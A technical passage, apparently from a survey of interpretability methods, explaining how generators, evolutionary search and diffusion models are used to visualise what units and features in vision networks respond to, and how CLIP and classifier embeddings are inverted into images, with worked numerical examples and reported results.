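The ε₁ term moves the image towards natural images of any kind, and the ε₂ term moves it towards the class. The last term is random noise with standard deviation ε₃, which helps the search move between kinds of image. Strictly, the first two terms should have the same multiplier, but separate ones worked better.

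Earlier methods are then special cases. If p(x) is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero with variance s², the gradient of its logarithm is −x/s². This pulls each pixel towards zero in proportion to its value, as decay does. The penalty on the code in DGN-AM pulls h towards zero in the same way.

| Method | Searches over | ε₁ (prior) | ε₂ (class) | ε₃ (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | Pixels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
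| Ascent with decay λ | Pixels | λ | 1 | 0 |
| DGN-AM | Code | λ | 1 | 0 |
| Plug and Play, final version | Code | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

This reading is also a reason to maximise the logarithm of the class probability. Nguyen and colleagues report that this target worked well, possibly because a strong prior removes the difficulty that *Feature Visualization* describes.

A Gaussian is a poor description of which codes real photographs produce, so the new method learns a better one from data. It does so with a denoising autoencoder, a network R trained to remove noise of variance σ² from its input. The correction that R makes points towards more probable inputs:

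∂log p(h)/∂h ≈ (R(h) − h)/σ²

For example, a single code element might have mean 0 and variance 4, with added noise of variance 0.04. If the noisy value is 2, the best estimate of the original is 2 × 4/4.04 = 1.980. The correction is −0.020, and dividing it by the noise variance gives a value close to the true gradient, −2/4 = −0.5. Diffusion models rely on the same link between removing noise and finding probable images.

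Learning this prior took several attempts. An autoencoder for pixels made the images blurrier over time and changed them very slowly. An autoencoder with seven layers, trained directly on the codes, gave images much like those of DGN-AM. What worked was to let the generator and its encoder do the job together, with R(h) = E(G(h)). The code becomes an image and the encoder reads the image back into a code. If the code was unrealistic, the generator tends to draw a realistic image anyway, and the new code describes that image. The update becomes

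h ← h + ε₁ (E(G(h)) − h) + ε₂ · ∂log p(c | G(h))/∂h + N(0, ε₃²)

A test on the class "planetarium" varied only ε₁. At zero, the search stayed on the same planetarium. At small values, it moved from one planetarium to another, and at large values it drifted to generic images unrelated to the class.

The best version is only loosely a sampler. The noise it adds at each step is about 10⁻¹⁷, too small to change a number near 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the variety must come mostly from the prior term and from different starting points. The method also omits a step that exact samplers use to reject some moves. If 30% of the images it generates for a class show night scenes, night scenes may not make up 30% of p(x | c).

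The images were still a clear advance for their time. A separate classifier, Inception, assigned 59.6% of them to the intended class, compared with 10.1% of the smaller images from AC-GAN, an earlier generator, and 76.1% of real photographs. They varied less than photographs, scoring 0.23 against 0.10 on a measure of similarity between images of the same class.

The method can show several kinds of things that activate the same hidden unit. Nguyen and colleagues ran ten 200-step searches on a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that earlier work had called a face detector. They discarded images that activated the unit weakly compared with other channels at the same position, and displayed 400 of the rest. These included human faces at different angles, dog faces, masks, and houses with windows placed like eye sockets. A list of the photographs that activate the unit most could easily have left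 out the houses.

The method is called "Plug and Play" because the probed network can be swapped without retraining the generator. With a captioning network, it drew red and blue cars on request but failed on "people" and "giraffe", which are not among the ImageNet categories in the generator's training data. It also produced some unrecognisable images with high-scoring captions. A generator makes adversarial patterns rarer, but the search can still find them.

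### XDream: searching without gradients

All these methods need the probed network's weights, because the gradient passes through them. Nobody can backpropagate through a monkey's brain, and the owner of a commercial model may not release its weights. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, examined a method for such cases, XDream, which needs only one score per image. It uses the same family of generators as DGN-AM and replaces the gradient with a genetic algorithm:

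1. Start with 20 random codes and generate an image from each.
2. Show the images to the unit or neuron and record its responses.
3. Choose two parent codes for each new code, with stronger responses making a code more likely to be chosen.
4. Take a random half of the elements from one parent and the rest from the other.
5. Add random noise to half of the elements.
6. Repeat with the 20 new codes.

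A code's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to exp(s · r/d), where r is the response to the code's image, d is the standard deviation of the 20 responses, and s is a setting with a default of 2. At that default, a code whose response is one standard deviation higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to become a parent.

A search takes 500 generations, or 10,000 images, about as many as an experimenter can show while recording from one neuron. CaffeNet's "goldfish" logit reached 30.67 for the best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs, 40.55 for the best of all 1.4 million, and 72.42 for the XDream image. In macaques, the method produced images that drove neurons more strongly than a large set of natural pictures did.

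Most of the systematic tests used artificial units, since recording time is scarce. Xiao and Kreiman compared XDream with photographs on seven networks, at four layers each and usually with 100 units per layer. One network was trained on scenes and the rest on ImageNet. In 26 of the 28 layers, XDream's images typically activated the units more than the best ImageNet photograph did. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. DGN-AM's images became less clear the more a network's architecture differed from CaffeNet's, but XDream still reached high activations on such networks.

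Xiao and Kreiman's comparison of generators supports the same conclusion. They tested generators for all eight layers of CaffeNet, and a version that evolved raw pixels. Generators for the fourth layer and above reached similarly high activations, though the one for the eighth was somewhat behind. The fifth-layer generator did well even though DGN-AM had produced only repeated fragments with a generator for that layer. Evolving raw pixels worked poorly except on units in the second layer, where nearly every method worked. A generator trained on photographs of places did about as well as one trained on ImageNet.

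Activations from ten different random starts varied by less than 10%. The images differed in detail but had similar colours and shapes. Xiao and Kreiman also generated images from codes halfway between those of two such results. In the later layers, these images activated the unit less than either result did, which suggests that the two results lie on separate peaks or on a curved ridge. Starting from the best ImageNet photographs gave somewhat higher activations in all but the early layer, so 10,000 images are not always enough to reach the highest peak.

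Real neurons add a further difficulty because their responses to the same image vary. If an image evokes 20 spikes on average and the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is √20 ≈ 4.5 spikes, while a 5% improvement adds only one spike. Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with a method that estimates the gradient from small random changes to a code. The gradient method did better in CaffeNet's sixth layer and class outputs when there was no noise, but with noise it did worse in every layer tested and often found no good image, presumably because noise hides the small differences it depends on. The genetic algorithm, which compares images that differ more, beat the best ImageNet photograph for about half of the units in every layer tested except the last, even when a good photograph evoked only five spikes.

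The choice of generator had a larger effect in macaque brains than in CaffeNet's upper layers. Wang and Ponce ran their paired searches in macaques with a later evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, which adapts the spread of its trial codes during the search. They used DeePSim, Dosovitskiy and Brox's generator for the sixth layer, to produce textures, and BigGAN, which is worse at reproducing an arbitrary photograph, to produce photograph-like objects. They counted a search as successful if the neurons' firing rose significantly above its initial level.

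| Visual area, from early to late | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In artificial networks, DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested, including the class outputs, whether the search used gradients or evolution. A less realistic generator that can produce more kinds of image is therefore the better choice for finding a strong response. In the brain, BigGAN's first images evoked stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas, so responses at the start of a search did not predict DeePSim's advantage. BigGAN started higher even in V1, where none of its searches improved on the first images.

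## Using a diffusion model to show what a unit prefers

Text-to-image diffusion models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, so they can draw many things that a generator trained on ImageNet cannot. Stable Diffusion, which most of the methods below use, removes noise from a compressed image z, and a decoder then turns z into pixels. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and a denoising network uses them when it estimates the noise ε in z.

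A widely used version of the denoising step, DDIM, estimates the clean image and then adds back a smaller amount of the estimated noise:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t

z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε

The number α_t rises from almost 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. Suppose one value in z_t is 1, the estimated noise is 0.5, and α rises from 0.36 to 0.64 in the next step. The estimated clean value is (1 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1, and the value in z becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. DDIM adds no new randomness, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the final image. A search for images that activate a unit can change the prompt, the starting noise or the partly denoised image.

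### Searching for a prompt

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, changed the prompt. Their method, DiffExplainer, runs as follows:

1. Write a prompt with some fixed words and one or more blanks, and put an adjustable vector in each blank.
2. Draw new starting noise and generate an image, using a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps.
3. Run the image through the probed network and record the target's activation.
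4. Backpropagate through the network and all the denoising steps to the vectors, and update them.
5. Repeat from step 2. At the end, generate several images from the same vectors with different noise.

The new noise in step 2 matters because vectors tuned to one noise pattern tend to work only with that pattern. The fixed words can narrow the search. For example, starting the prompt with "A texture of" produces the textures that most raise a class score.

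For CaffeNet's "bee" class, DiffExplainer produced flowers without bees, whereas DGN-AM had produced bees. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled. Pennisi and colleagues conclude that DGN-AM can hide a network's reliance on context, because its generator reproduces the kinds of image it was trained on. If CaffeNet classifies the flower images as "bee", flowers can be enough for that label, though this wouldn't show that the network ignores bees. Photographs of flowers without bees would be a more direct test.

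The researchers also automated the search for *spurious* units, which respond to something other than the class object. They took the five most important units for each of 90 classes in a robust ResNet-50. For each unit, they generated ten images that raised both the unit's activation and the class score, then used a second model to outline the class object. They counted a unit as spurious if the object covered too little of the images.

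Pennisi and colleagues compared their results with Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people have labelled such units as spurious or core. Agreement exceeded 80% for animate classes whose five units all had the same label, but fell to about 50% for classes with mixed labels. They blame the human labels, which relied on heatmaps, but the comparison can't establish whether the labels or their own results are wrong. They also report that some starting seeds lead to poor local maxima and unclear images.

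*DEXTER* replaces the free vectors with real words, so that people can read the prompt. It uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Adjustable vectors in front of an incomplete sentence influence which words BERT fills in, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence. The gradient runs from the classifier back to these vectors. Picking a single word would normally block the gradient, so the method uses Gumbel-softmax, which selects one word but passes back a gradient as if the choice were gradual.

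The gradient becomes very weak over such a long path. The method therefore tracks which word in each blank has given the best average activation so far, and also trains BERT's choice towards that word. A test on 30 ImageNet classes counted how many of 100 generated images activated the intended class:

| Source of the prompt | 15 classes with spurious features | 15 classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
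| Class name alone | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| ChatGPT description | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER without the extra training signal | 15.5 | 8.1 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For classes with core features, prompting with the class name works almost as well as the search. The search mainly helps when the classifier relies on context that the class name doesn't mention. The results varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 31 for DEXTER's spurious group.

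### Finding biases in a dataset

Two of *DEXTER*'s experiments used datasets with known biases. In the CelebA collection of faces, few of the people labelled "blonde" are men. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, so a classifier can fail on waterbirds photographed on land. The method found words that activated each class, used CLIP to find dataset images matching those words, and retrained the classifier to do better on the groups where it had performed worst.

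Worst-group accuracy was 91.3% on CelebA and 90.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 47.7% and 62.6% after ordinary training. The same kind of retraining with correct group labels gave similar results, 90.0% and 89.9%. Average accuracy fell by three to five percentage points. The search for words needed no data, but the grouping and retraining used dataset images.

Another experiment used two classifiers that distinguish people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One classifier's training data had too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one, while the other's data were balanced. The method generated 50 images per class, and a language model captioned them and wrote a report on possible biases. People who knew about the biases gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5, and the reports closely resembled ones written from the training images. These results don't show how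 often the method misses a bias or reports one that isn't there.

In a comparison, 100 crowd workers more often judged DEXTER's images to match the classifier's focus in meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's to match it in shape, texture and colour. This is consistent with words specifying objects better than they specify exact appearance.

Both methods need gradients from the probed network. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a search that uses only the classifier's output scores, just as XDream uses only neural responses. Language-model agents review earlier prompts and their scores, then write a new prompt.

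### Changing the starting noise

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, gave the search much more freedom. It changes the starting noise and the text vectors, with a separate copy of the vectors for each denoising step. To visualise a neuron, it proceeds as follows:

1. Ask a vision-language model to list the objects in the five training photographs that activate the neuron most.
2. Generate eight images of each object, and start from the prompt for the object with the highest average activation.
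3. Run the entire denoising process, decode the image and record the neuron's activation.
4. Backpropagate through the entire process, and update the starting noise and all the text vectors.
5. Repeat from step 3.

The program can't keep all the intermediate results in memory, so it recomputes them during the backward pass. It also averages the gradient over random crops of the image with added noise, because adversarial patterns are still possible.

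The method showed differences between four neurons that all respond to water. Each responded strongly to images of one kind of water, such as a particular type of surface, but not to the images made for the other three. Images from the plain prompt "a photograph of a water" activated two of the neurons only weakly, while the search produced images that activated each of these two more than any training photograph did. Each result shows only one thing that a neuron responds to, and the first prompt depends on the training photographs.

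The search can also start from a real photograph. Augustin and colleagues found initial noise and text vectors that reproduced the photograph, then raised or lowered a neuron's activation while penalising changes to the main object. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed sand. The crab barely changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. An older method that changes pixels reached higher activations, but its images showed mostly artificial patterns.

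Another variant searches for images on which two classifiers disagree, by maximising the difference between their probabilities for a class. Augustin and colleagues compared an ImageNet classifier with a CLIP model that matches images to class names. The search produced images of a spoon on a wooden table, which CLIP classified as "wooden spoon", and of a bar in outer space, which it classified as "space bar". CLIP made the same mistakes on real pictures with the same content, so the errors were not peculiar to Stable Diffusion's images.

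### Changing each denoising step

Zhou and colleagues developed a method, EnergyDPS, that changes the image during denoising and needs no prompt:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Estimate the clean image from the current noisy one.
3. Take an ordinary denoising step.
4. Run the estimated clean image through the probed network, and backpropagate from the activation to the current noisy image. Add a multiple of this gradient to the result of step 3.
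5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

The image is finished after a single pass, whereas the other gradient methods generate a complete image for every update.

| Method | What the search changes | Where the gradient runs |
|---|---|---|
| DiffExplainer | Prompt vectors | Through all denoising steps |
| DEXTER | Words in the prompt | Through all denoising steps and BERT |
| DiG-IN | Starting noise, and text vectors for each step | Through all denoising steps |
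| EnergyDPS | The partly denoised image | Through one estimate of the clean image at a time |

### A distribution instead of one best image

EnergyDPS aims to produce a representative set of images. Let p(x) be the share of image x among natural images, and s(x) the activation it produces. Zhou and colleagues look for a new distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while its average activation reaches a chosen level. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

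KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

which is zero when the distributions are the same. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where a larger β gives a higher average activation. If s is the logarithm of a class probability and β is 1, this becomes the product p(x)p(c | x) used in Plug and Play Generative Networks.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image, and β = 2:

| Kind of image | Share in p | Activation s | p · exp(2s) | Share in q |
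|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.09 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.32 |
| Third | 0.01 | 2 | 0.546 | 0.26 |

The weights in the fourth column add up to 2.111, and dividing each by this total gives its share in q. (The shares add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Maximising the activation would return only the third kind, which makes up 1% of natural images. With β = 4, the shares are 0.03, 0.14 and 0.84, so q also concentrates on the third kind as β grows. There is no single correct β. At β = 2, 43% of the images drawn from q don't activate the unit at all, which may be too many for someone trying to see what it responds to.

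Selecting the most activating dataset images works more like a cutoff. Keeping only images with an activation of at least 1 gives 90% of the second kind and 10% of the third, with an average activation of 1.1. At β = 2.40, q has the same average, with 29% of the first kind, 32% of the second and 39% of the third. The KL divergence from p is 1.51 for q and 2.30 for the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues prove that, at the same average activation, q is never further from p than the cutoff distribution is. A cutoff also tends to select images just above the threshold, so a small change in the threshold can change many of the selected images.

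### Why the best image can be untypical

The most probable outcome can be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of each flip. Yet almost every run has about 60 heads, because vastly more sequences have about that many.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with d independent values drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable point is all zeros, but the squares of the values add up to d on average, so samples usually lie about √d away from it. With d = 100, the typical distance is 10, and the chance of a sample falling within 5 is less than one in a million. An image has many thousands of dimensions, which makes the chance far smaller. Small errors in the search don't solve the problem, since they only spread the results over a small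 region around the peak.

Activation maximisation with a penalty finds a peak in the same sense, so its image may combine many details that are individually favourable but rarely occur together. But natural images don't follow a simple bell curve, so we can't use the calculation to work out how untypical a particular image is.

Images that maximise a feature's activation can leave out some of what the feature responds to. At low activations of one SAE feature in DINOv3, EnergyDPS produced green surfaces with lines like those on a tennis court. At high activations, it produced tennis balls, often without the court. A researcher who saw only the high-activation images would probably have described the feature as a ball detector. But the generator may have added some of the courts because courts and balls occur together in photographs.

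### What prompts can't express

Prompt methods can reach only those distributions that some prompt produces. Let q* be the ideal distribution given by the formula above, and q any distribution from a prompt with at least the same average activation. Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q*‖p) + KL(q‖q*)

The last term is how much is lost by using the prompt. It is small if the unit responds to something a prompt can specify, such as a dog, and larger if the unit responds to an exact curve or texture that words can't describe well.

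The evidence for this is limited but consistent. On a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. The plain "water" prompts in DiG-IN also failed to activate specialised neurons. DiffExplainer can reach high activations because its vectors don't have to correspond to words, but its images for SAE features often looked unrelated to the photographs that activated those features most.

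### EnergyDPS on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and with MACO, which searches over the phases of the waves that make up an image. They used 100 random SAE features from a convolutional version of DINOv3, and tuned each method to reach roughly the same activation as the top four ImageNet photographs. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic scores for image quality. For the human ratings, four people rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced it.

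| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Seconds per sample | 48 | 217 | 96 |

All four raters scored EnergyDPS highest, as did two AI models, but the raters disagreed about the size of the difference. One gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. The published averages don't quite match the individual scores, which average 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS. Using the individual scores reverses the order of MACO and DiffExplainer, but EnergyDPS still scores highest.

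A clear shared concept may not be what activates the feature. The ratings don't test this, and the automatic scores are even less informative about it. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which was still higher than for MACO or DiffExplainer. A generator trained only on faces is poorly suited to showing tennis balls or candles, so realistic images seem to score well whether or not they explain the feature. In a deeper layer, EnergyDPS and MACO had almost the same QualiCLIP score, at 0.428 and 0.427.

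EnergyDPS also made SAE features easier to interpret than neurons. GPT-5.4 rated images for 100 of each and scored 74% of the SAE features above 2.5, but only 28% of the neurons.

The images are only approximate samples from q. Exact sampling would require averaging exp(βs) over all the clean images that a noisy image could become. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of one estimated clean image. If the position of some stripes is uncertain, this estimate blurs them to grey, just as a generator trained only on pixel error does. Grey doesn't activate a stripe detector, although each of the possible striped images would. Zhou and colleagues accept this error because an exact method would require training a new network for every feature. They also acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural patterns that the probed network uses. Adding a text target to the guidance can change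 what the images show even when the activation stays about the same.

EnergyDPS takes twice as long as MACO and uses nearly twice as much memory, though both are much faster than a full search through ImageNet, which took 4,252 seconds. DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class.

### Features inside a diffusion model

The probed network can be the diffusion model itself. Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualised SAE features from one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on many artistic styles. A feature can play different roles at different stages of denoising, so they first recorded when it was often among the 20 most active features and chose up to three peaks. They then generated a starting image by *steering*, which means adding the feature's direction to the layer's activations during generation. From there, they ran 100 steps of gradient ascent on the compressed image z and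 decoded the result.

Searching over z was about ten times faster than searching over pixels, and it avoided the checkerboards that the decoder adds to the gradient. But the search pushed values in z outside their normal range of −3 to 3. The decoder had been trained on few such values, and the decoded images came out overexposed, with garish colours.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski added two penalties:

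R_range = mean of max(|z| − 3, 0)²

R_moment = |mean(z)| + |standard deviation(z) − 1|

If z had only the values 1, −2 and 5, the range penalty would be (0 + 0 + 4)/3 = 1.33. If every value were 2.9, the range penalty would be zero, although such an image would be just as unusual, and the moment penalty would be 2.9 + 1 = 3.9. The final settings for SAE features gave both penalties a weight of 0.5. For individual channels of the layer, only the range penalty helped.

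The penalties affected more than colour. One feature produced a muddy texture at first, but produced cables after the researchers added the moment penalty and stronger random transformations. Cable-like structures also appeared in the dataset images that activated this feature. Another feature produced human figures at two of its three peaks. Its highest activation came at the peak where it was least often active, so examining only the peak where it was most often active would have missed the strongest response.

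The search needs a steered image to start from, so some of the content could come from steering. This is unlikely for the feature that responds to diagonal compositions, since its steered images had no diagonal structure. For another feature, the start and final images both showed flowers, so it is less clear what the search added. The study covers only one layer, and the researchers chose the settings and judged the results by eye.

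These images show what activates a feature, which can differ from the effect on the output that steering shows. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *D-Scope* that interpreting a feature in a diffusion model doesn't establish that it can control what the model generates. They identify features from the image patches that activate them most, and separately test how each feature's direction changes the generated images.

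## Changing pixels to match a whole embedding

Activation maximisation changes an image to raise a single unit's activation. When the target is a whole embedding, the image is changed so that the network represents it in the same way as a chosen image or sentence. The aim is then to match the target's activations rather than maximise them. If a photograph of a candle gives a unit an activation of 4, an image that gives 3 is a closer match for that unit than one that gives 14.

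Let E(x) be the embedding of image x and h₀ the target embedding. The search usually has one of two objectives:

minimise ‖E(x) − h₀‖² / ‖h₀‖²

maximise cos(E(x), h₀) = E(x) · h₀ / (‖E(x)‖ ‖h₀‖)

Dividing the squared distance by ‖h₀‖² makes it comparable between layers. Cosine doesn't depend on length. For the target (3, 4), the embedding (6, 8) has a perfect cosine of 1 but a squared distance of 25 before the division, while (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 and a squared distance of only 2. CLIP's training compares embeddings by cosine, so searches that target CLIP usually do the same. Length can still matter later. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) describes rescaling vectors found by cosine before passing them to a decoder that needs embeddings of a normal length.

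### Why many images fit

Suppose an image has four pixels, and its embedding consists of the average of the first two and the average of the last two. The pixel values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 match the target embedding (0.2, 0.8) exactly, and so do 0, 0.4, 1, 0.6. Adding any amount to one pixel in a pair and subtracting it from the other leaves the embedding unchanged, so there are 4 − 2 = 2 free directions.

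An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a common size for a CLIP embedding is 512. If an image matches the target exactly and small changes to its pixels can move all 512 embedding numbers independently, mathematicians call it a regular solution. Near it, the matching images form a smooth surface with 150,528 − 512 = 150,016 free directions, or 150,017 if only the cosine has to match. This count doesn't account for the limits on pixel values or show how many of the matching images look natural.

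A plain gradient search over pixels is unlikely to end at a natural image. Each step moves the image along a single direction, so 100 steps can change it along at most 100 of the 150,528 independent directions in pixel space. If the search starts from random pixels, almost all of the starting noise remains when the embedding matches the target.

When several images match the same embedding, the differences between them show what the network disregards. *un²CLIP* (2025) makes this point about decoders that produce several images from one CLIP embedding.

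### Inverting a classifier layer by layer

In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) applied this idea to a close copy of AlexNet. They started from random noise and minimised the normalised squared distance plus two penalties. One kept pixel values within a natural range, and the other was a form of total variation that squares the differences between neighbouring pixels. The usual form had produced isolated spikes because the network's pooling layers skip some positions, so they used the squared form even though it softens edges.

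They inverted every layer for 100 photographs that the network had not been trained on. They calculated the error by dividing the distance between the embeddings of the result and the original photograph by the average distance between the embeddings of two different photographs. An error of 100% would mean that the result matched no better than an unrelated photograph.

| Layer | Weight of the smoothness penalty | Error | What the reconstruction shows |
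|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 0.5 | 10.0% | Nearly the original photograph |
| Third convolutional layer | 5 | 14.4% | The same scene, less sharp |
| Fifth convolutional layer, after pooling | 50 | 19.0% | The same scene, fuzzier still |
| Sixth layer | 50 | 18.6% | Similar parts in a different arrangement |
| Logits | 50 | 8.5% | Some parts, often repeated at several positions and sizes |

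Reconstructions from the logits have the lowest error in the table, although they look least like the photographs. There are only 1,000 logits to match, and they do little to determine where objects appear in the image. From the logits of a flamingo photograph, the search produced an image with several flamingos or parts of flamingos in different places, and its logits are nearly the same as the photograph's.

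Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the penalty weights partly by how the images looked. Some of the growing fuzziness may therefore come from the penalty, whose weight is 100 times larger for the later layers than for the first. Lowering the weight to 0.5 for the logits reduced the error from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images then barely resembled natural ones.

A reconstruction can show what information an embedding discards, but only if it closely matches the target embedding, because a poor match may mean that the search failed. If a close match has the flamingo in the wrong place, the flamingo's position has little effect on the embedding. A correct detail doesn't necessarily show that the embedding retained it, since the prior could have supplied it. For example, a smoothness penalty favours a smooth blue sky regardless of the embedding.

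A detail missing from a reconstruction made by pixel search may still be in the embedding. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict a photograph from its embedding. The network recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the class probabilities. A trained network can learn to use faint traces of a detail, but these traces do little to guide a pixel search because they barely affect the distance it minimises.

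One can also match only part of an embedding. The channels in this network form two groups that stay separate through the first few layers. Although the network's design did not assign the groups different roles, reconstructions from one contained mostly broad areas of colour, and those from the other mostly fine differences between light and dark.

### Images from sentences

With CLIP, the target can be the embedding of an image or of a sentence. A sentence is a harder target because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy somewhat different regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. *FoCLIP* (2025) reports that even well-matched images and captions have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 or less, so an optimised image with a much higher similarity is closer to the sentence's embedding than real photographs are.

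Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, searched for images whose embeddings matched a sentence p:

maximise E_τ[cos(E(τ(x)), T(p))] − R(x)

Here T(p) is the text embedding, R penalises total variation and large pixel values, and τ is a random transformation that moves, rotates and rescales the image, changes its colours and sometimes adds noise. The search ran for 3,400 steps. The image started at 64 by 64 pixels and was enlarged to 128 and then 224, so the layout was settled before the detail.

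The images could combine things that rarely occur together, such as a panda working as a mad scientist or a castle held up by balloons. But the combinations were sometimes wrong, as when "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that CLIP treats a sentence largely as an unordered set of words.

They looked for gender bias by generating 100 images per prompt, each from a different random start, and using a second CLIP model to classify the person shown as a man or a woman.

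| Person described in the prompt | Images classified as women, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Successful university student | 2 |
| Person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| Person with a low-paying job | 3 |
| Thief, dangerous person or criminal | 4 |
| Nurse | 100 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 100 |
| Midwife | 100 |
| Firefighter | 1 |
| Construction worker | 1 |
| Mechanic | 3 |

When the prompt specified a gender, the classification agreed with it at least 98% of the time. The results for occupations followed familiar gender stereotypes, but rich people, poor people and criminals were all classified as men. CLIP seems to default to male when the prompt doesn't state a gender, unless the occupation suggests otherwise.

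These numbers probably exaggerate the strength of the bias. Even if images of male students can reach only a slightly higher cosine than images of female students, a search for the maximum could produce men almost every time. The second CLIP model may also share some of the first one's associations. Kazemi and colleagues warn that what appears in these images may not appear in ordinary uses of CLIP.

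The search also produced sexualised images. For some female celebrities' names, an automatic filter flagged up to 94 of 100 images as explicit, while the highest count for a male celebrity was 22. Even the prompt "a beautiful landscape" produced flagged images. With a model of the same architecture trained on LAION-2B, a different collection of captioned images, the highest count fell to 43. Since the search was the same, this suggests that the difference comes from the training data.

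### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generated much more natural-looking images from CLIP without a trained generator. (Earlier projects such as VQGAN-CLIP had used CLIP to steer one.) Their method builds the image as a sum of components P_r at every size from 1×1 to 224×224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize₂₂₄(P_r) )

The program enlarges each component to full size and adds them up, and tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search then runs as follows:

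1. Build the image from its components. To leave room for shifts, the canvas is 336 pixels wide instead of 224.
2. Make 32 copies, each shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction and covered with random noise of standard deviation 0.2.
3. Compute the cosine between each copy and the target with three CLIP models, which share an architecture but differ in their training data.
4. Average the gradients and update all the components at once, with a learning rate of 0.2.
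5. Repeat for 100 steps, then cut out the central 224 by 224 pixels.

The sum can still produce any image, because the 224×224 component could do so alone, but like the Fourier method, it changes which patterns grow fastest. Suppose a two-pixel image is the sum of one shared component and one component with a separate value for each pixel, and the step size is η. If the gradient with respect to the pixels is (1, 1), the gradient is 2 for the shared component and 1 for each separate value, so both pixels change by 3η. If it is (1, −1), the shared component's gradient is zero, and the pixels change by only η and −η. Brightening both pixels is therefore three times as fast as adding a stripe, and with 224 components the advantage of broad patterns is much larger.

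Fort and Whitaker use three images to show what the parts of the method contribute. Changing the pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern. Adding the shifts, noise and three models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and then adding the sum of components gave a natural-looking image. They report that neither the sum nor the shifts and noise are enough alone, and that using three models helps only marginally.

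They also point to the image spectrum. As in photographs, the power of the waves in a generated image fell roughly as 1/f², where f is how many times a wave fits across the image. But the sum could produce much of this by itself. A component needs at least 2f pixels per row to hold the wave. Each of its pixels covers (224/r)² pixels of the full image and adds up their gradients. The wave therefore grows in proportion to

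Σ (224/r)², for r from 2f to 224

which is roughly proportional to 1/f when f is small. Power is the square of a wave's strength, so a gradient with equal strength at all frequencies would produce a spectrum close to 1/f² in a single step. This calculation leaves out tanh and the details of the resizing, but it means that the spectrum is weak evidence of anything CLIP has learned about photographs.

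### Does CLIP contain generative knowledge?

Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained only to compare or classify images contain rich generative knowledge. The content of their pictures supports this. They generated recognisable volcanic eruptions in Iceland, winter nights in Cambridge and national flags. The shifts, noise and resizing contain no information about volcanoes or the Swiss flag, so that information must come from CLIP. When they used a photograph's embedding as the target, the results kept its main objects, layout and style, while the details varied.

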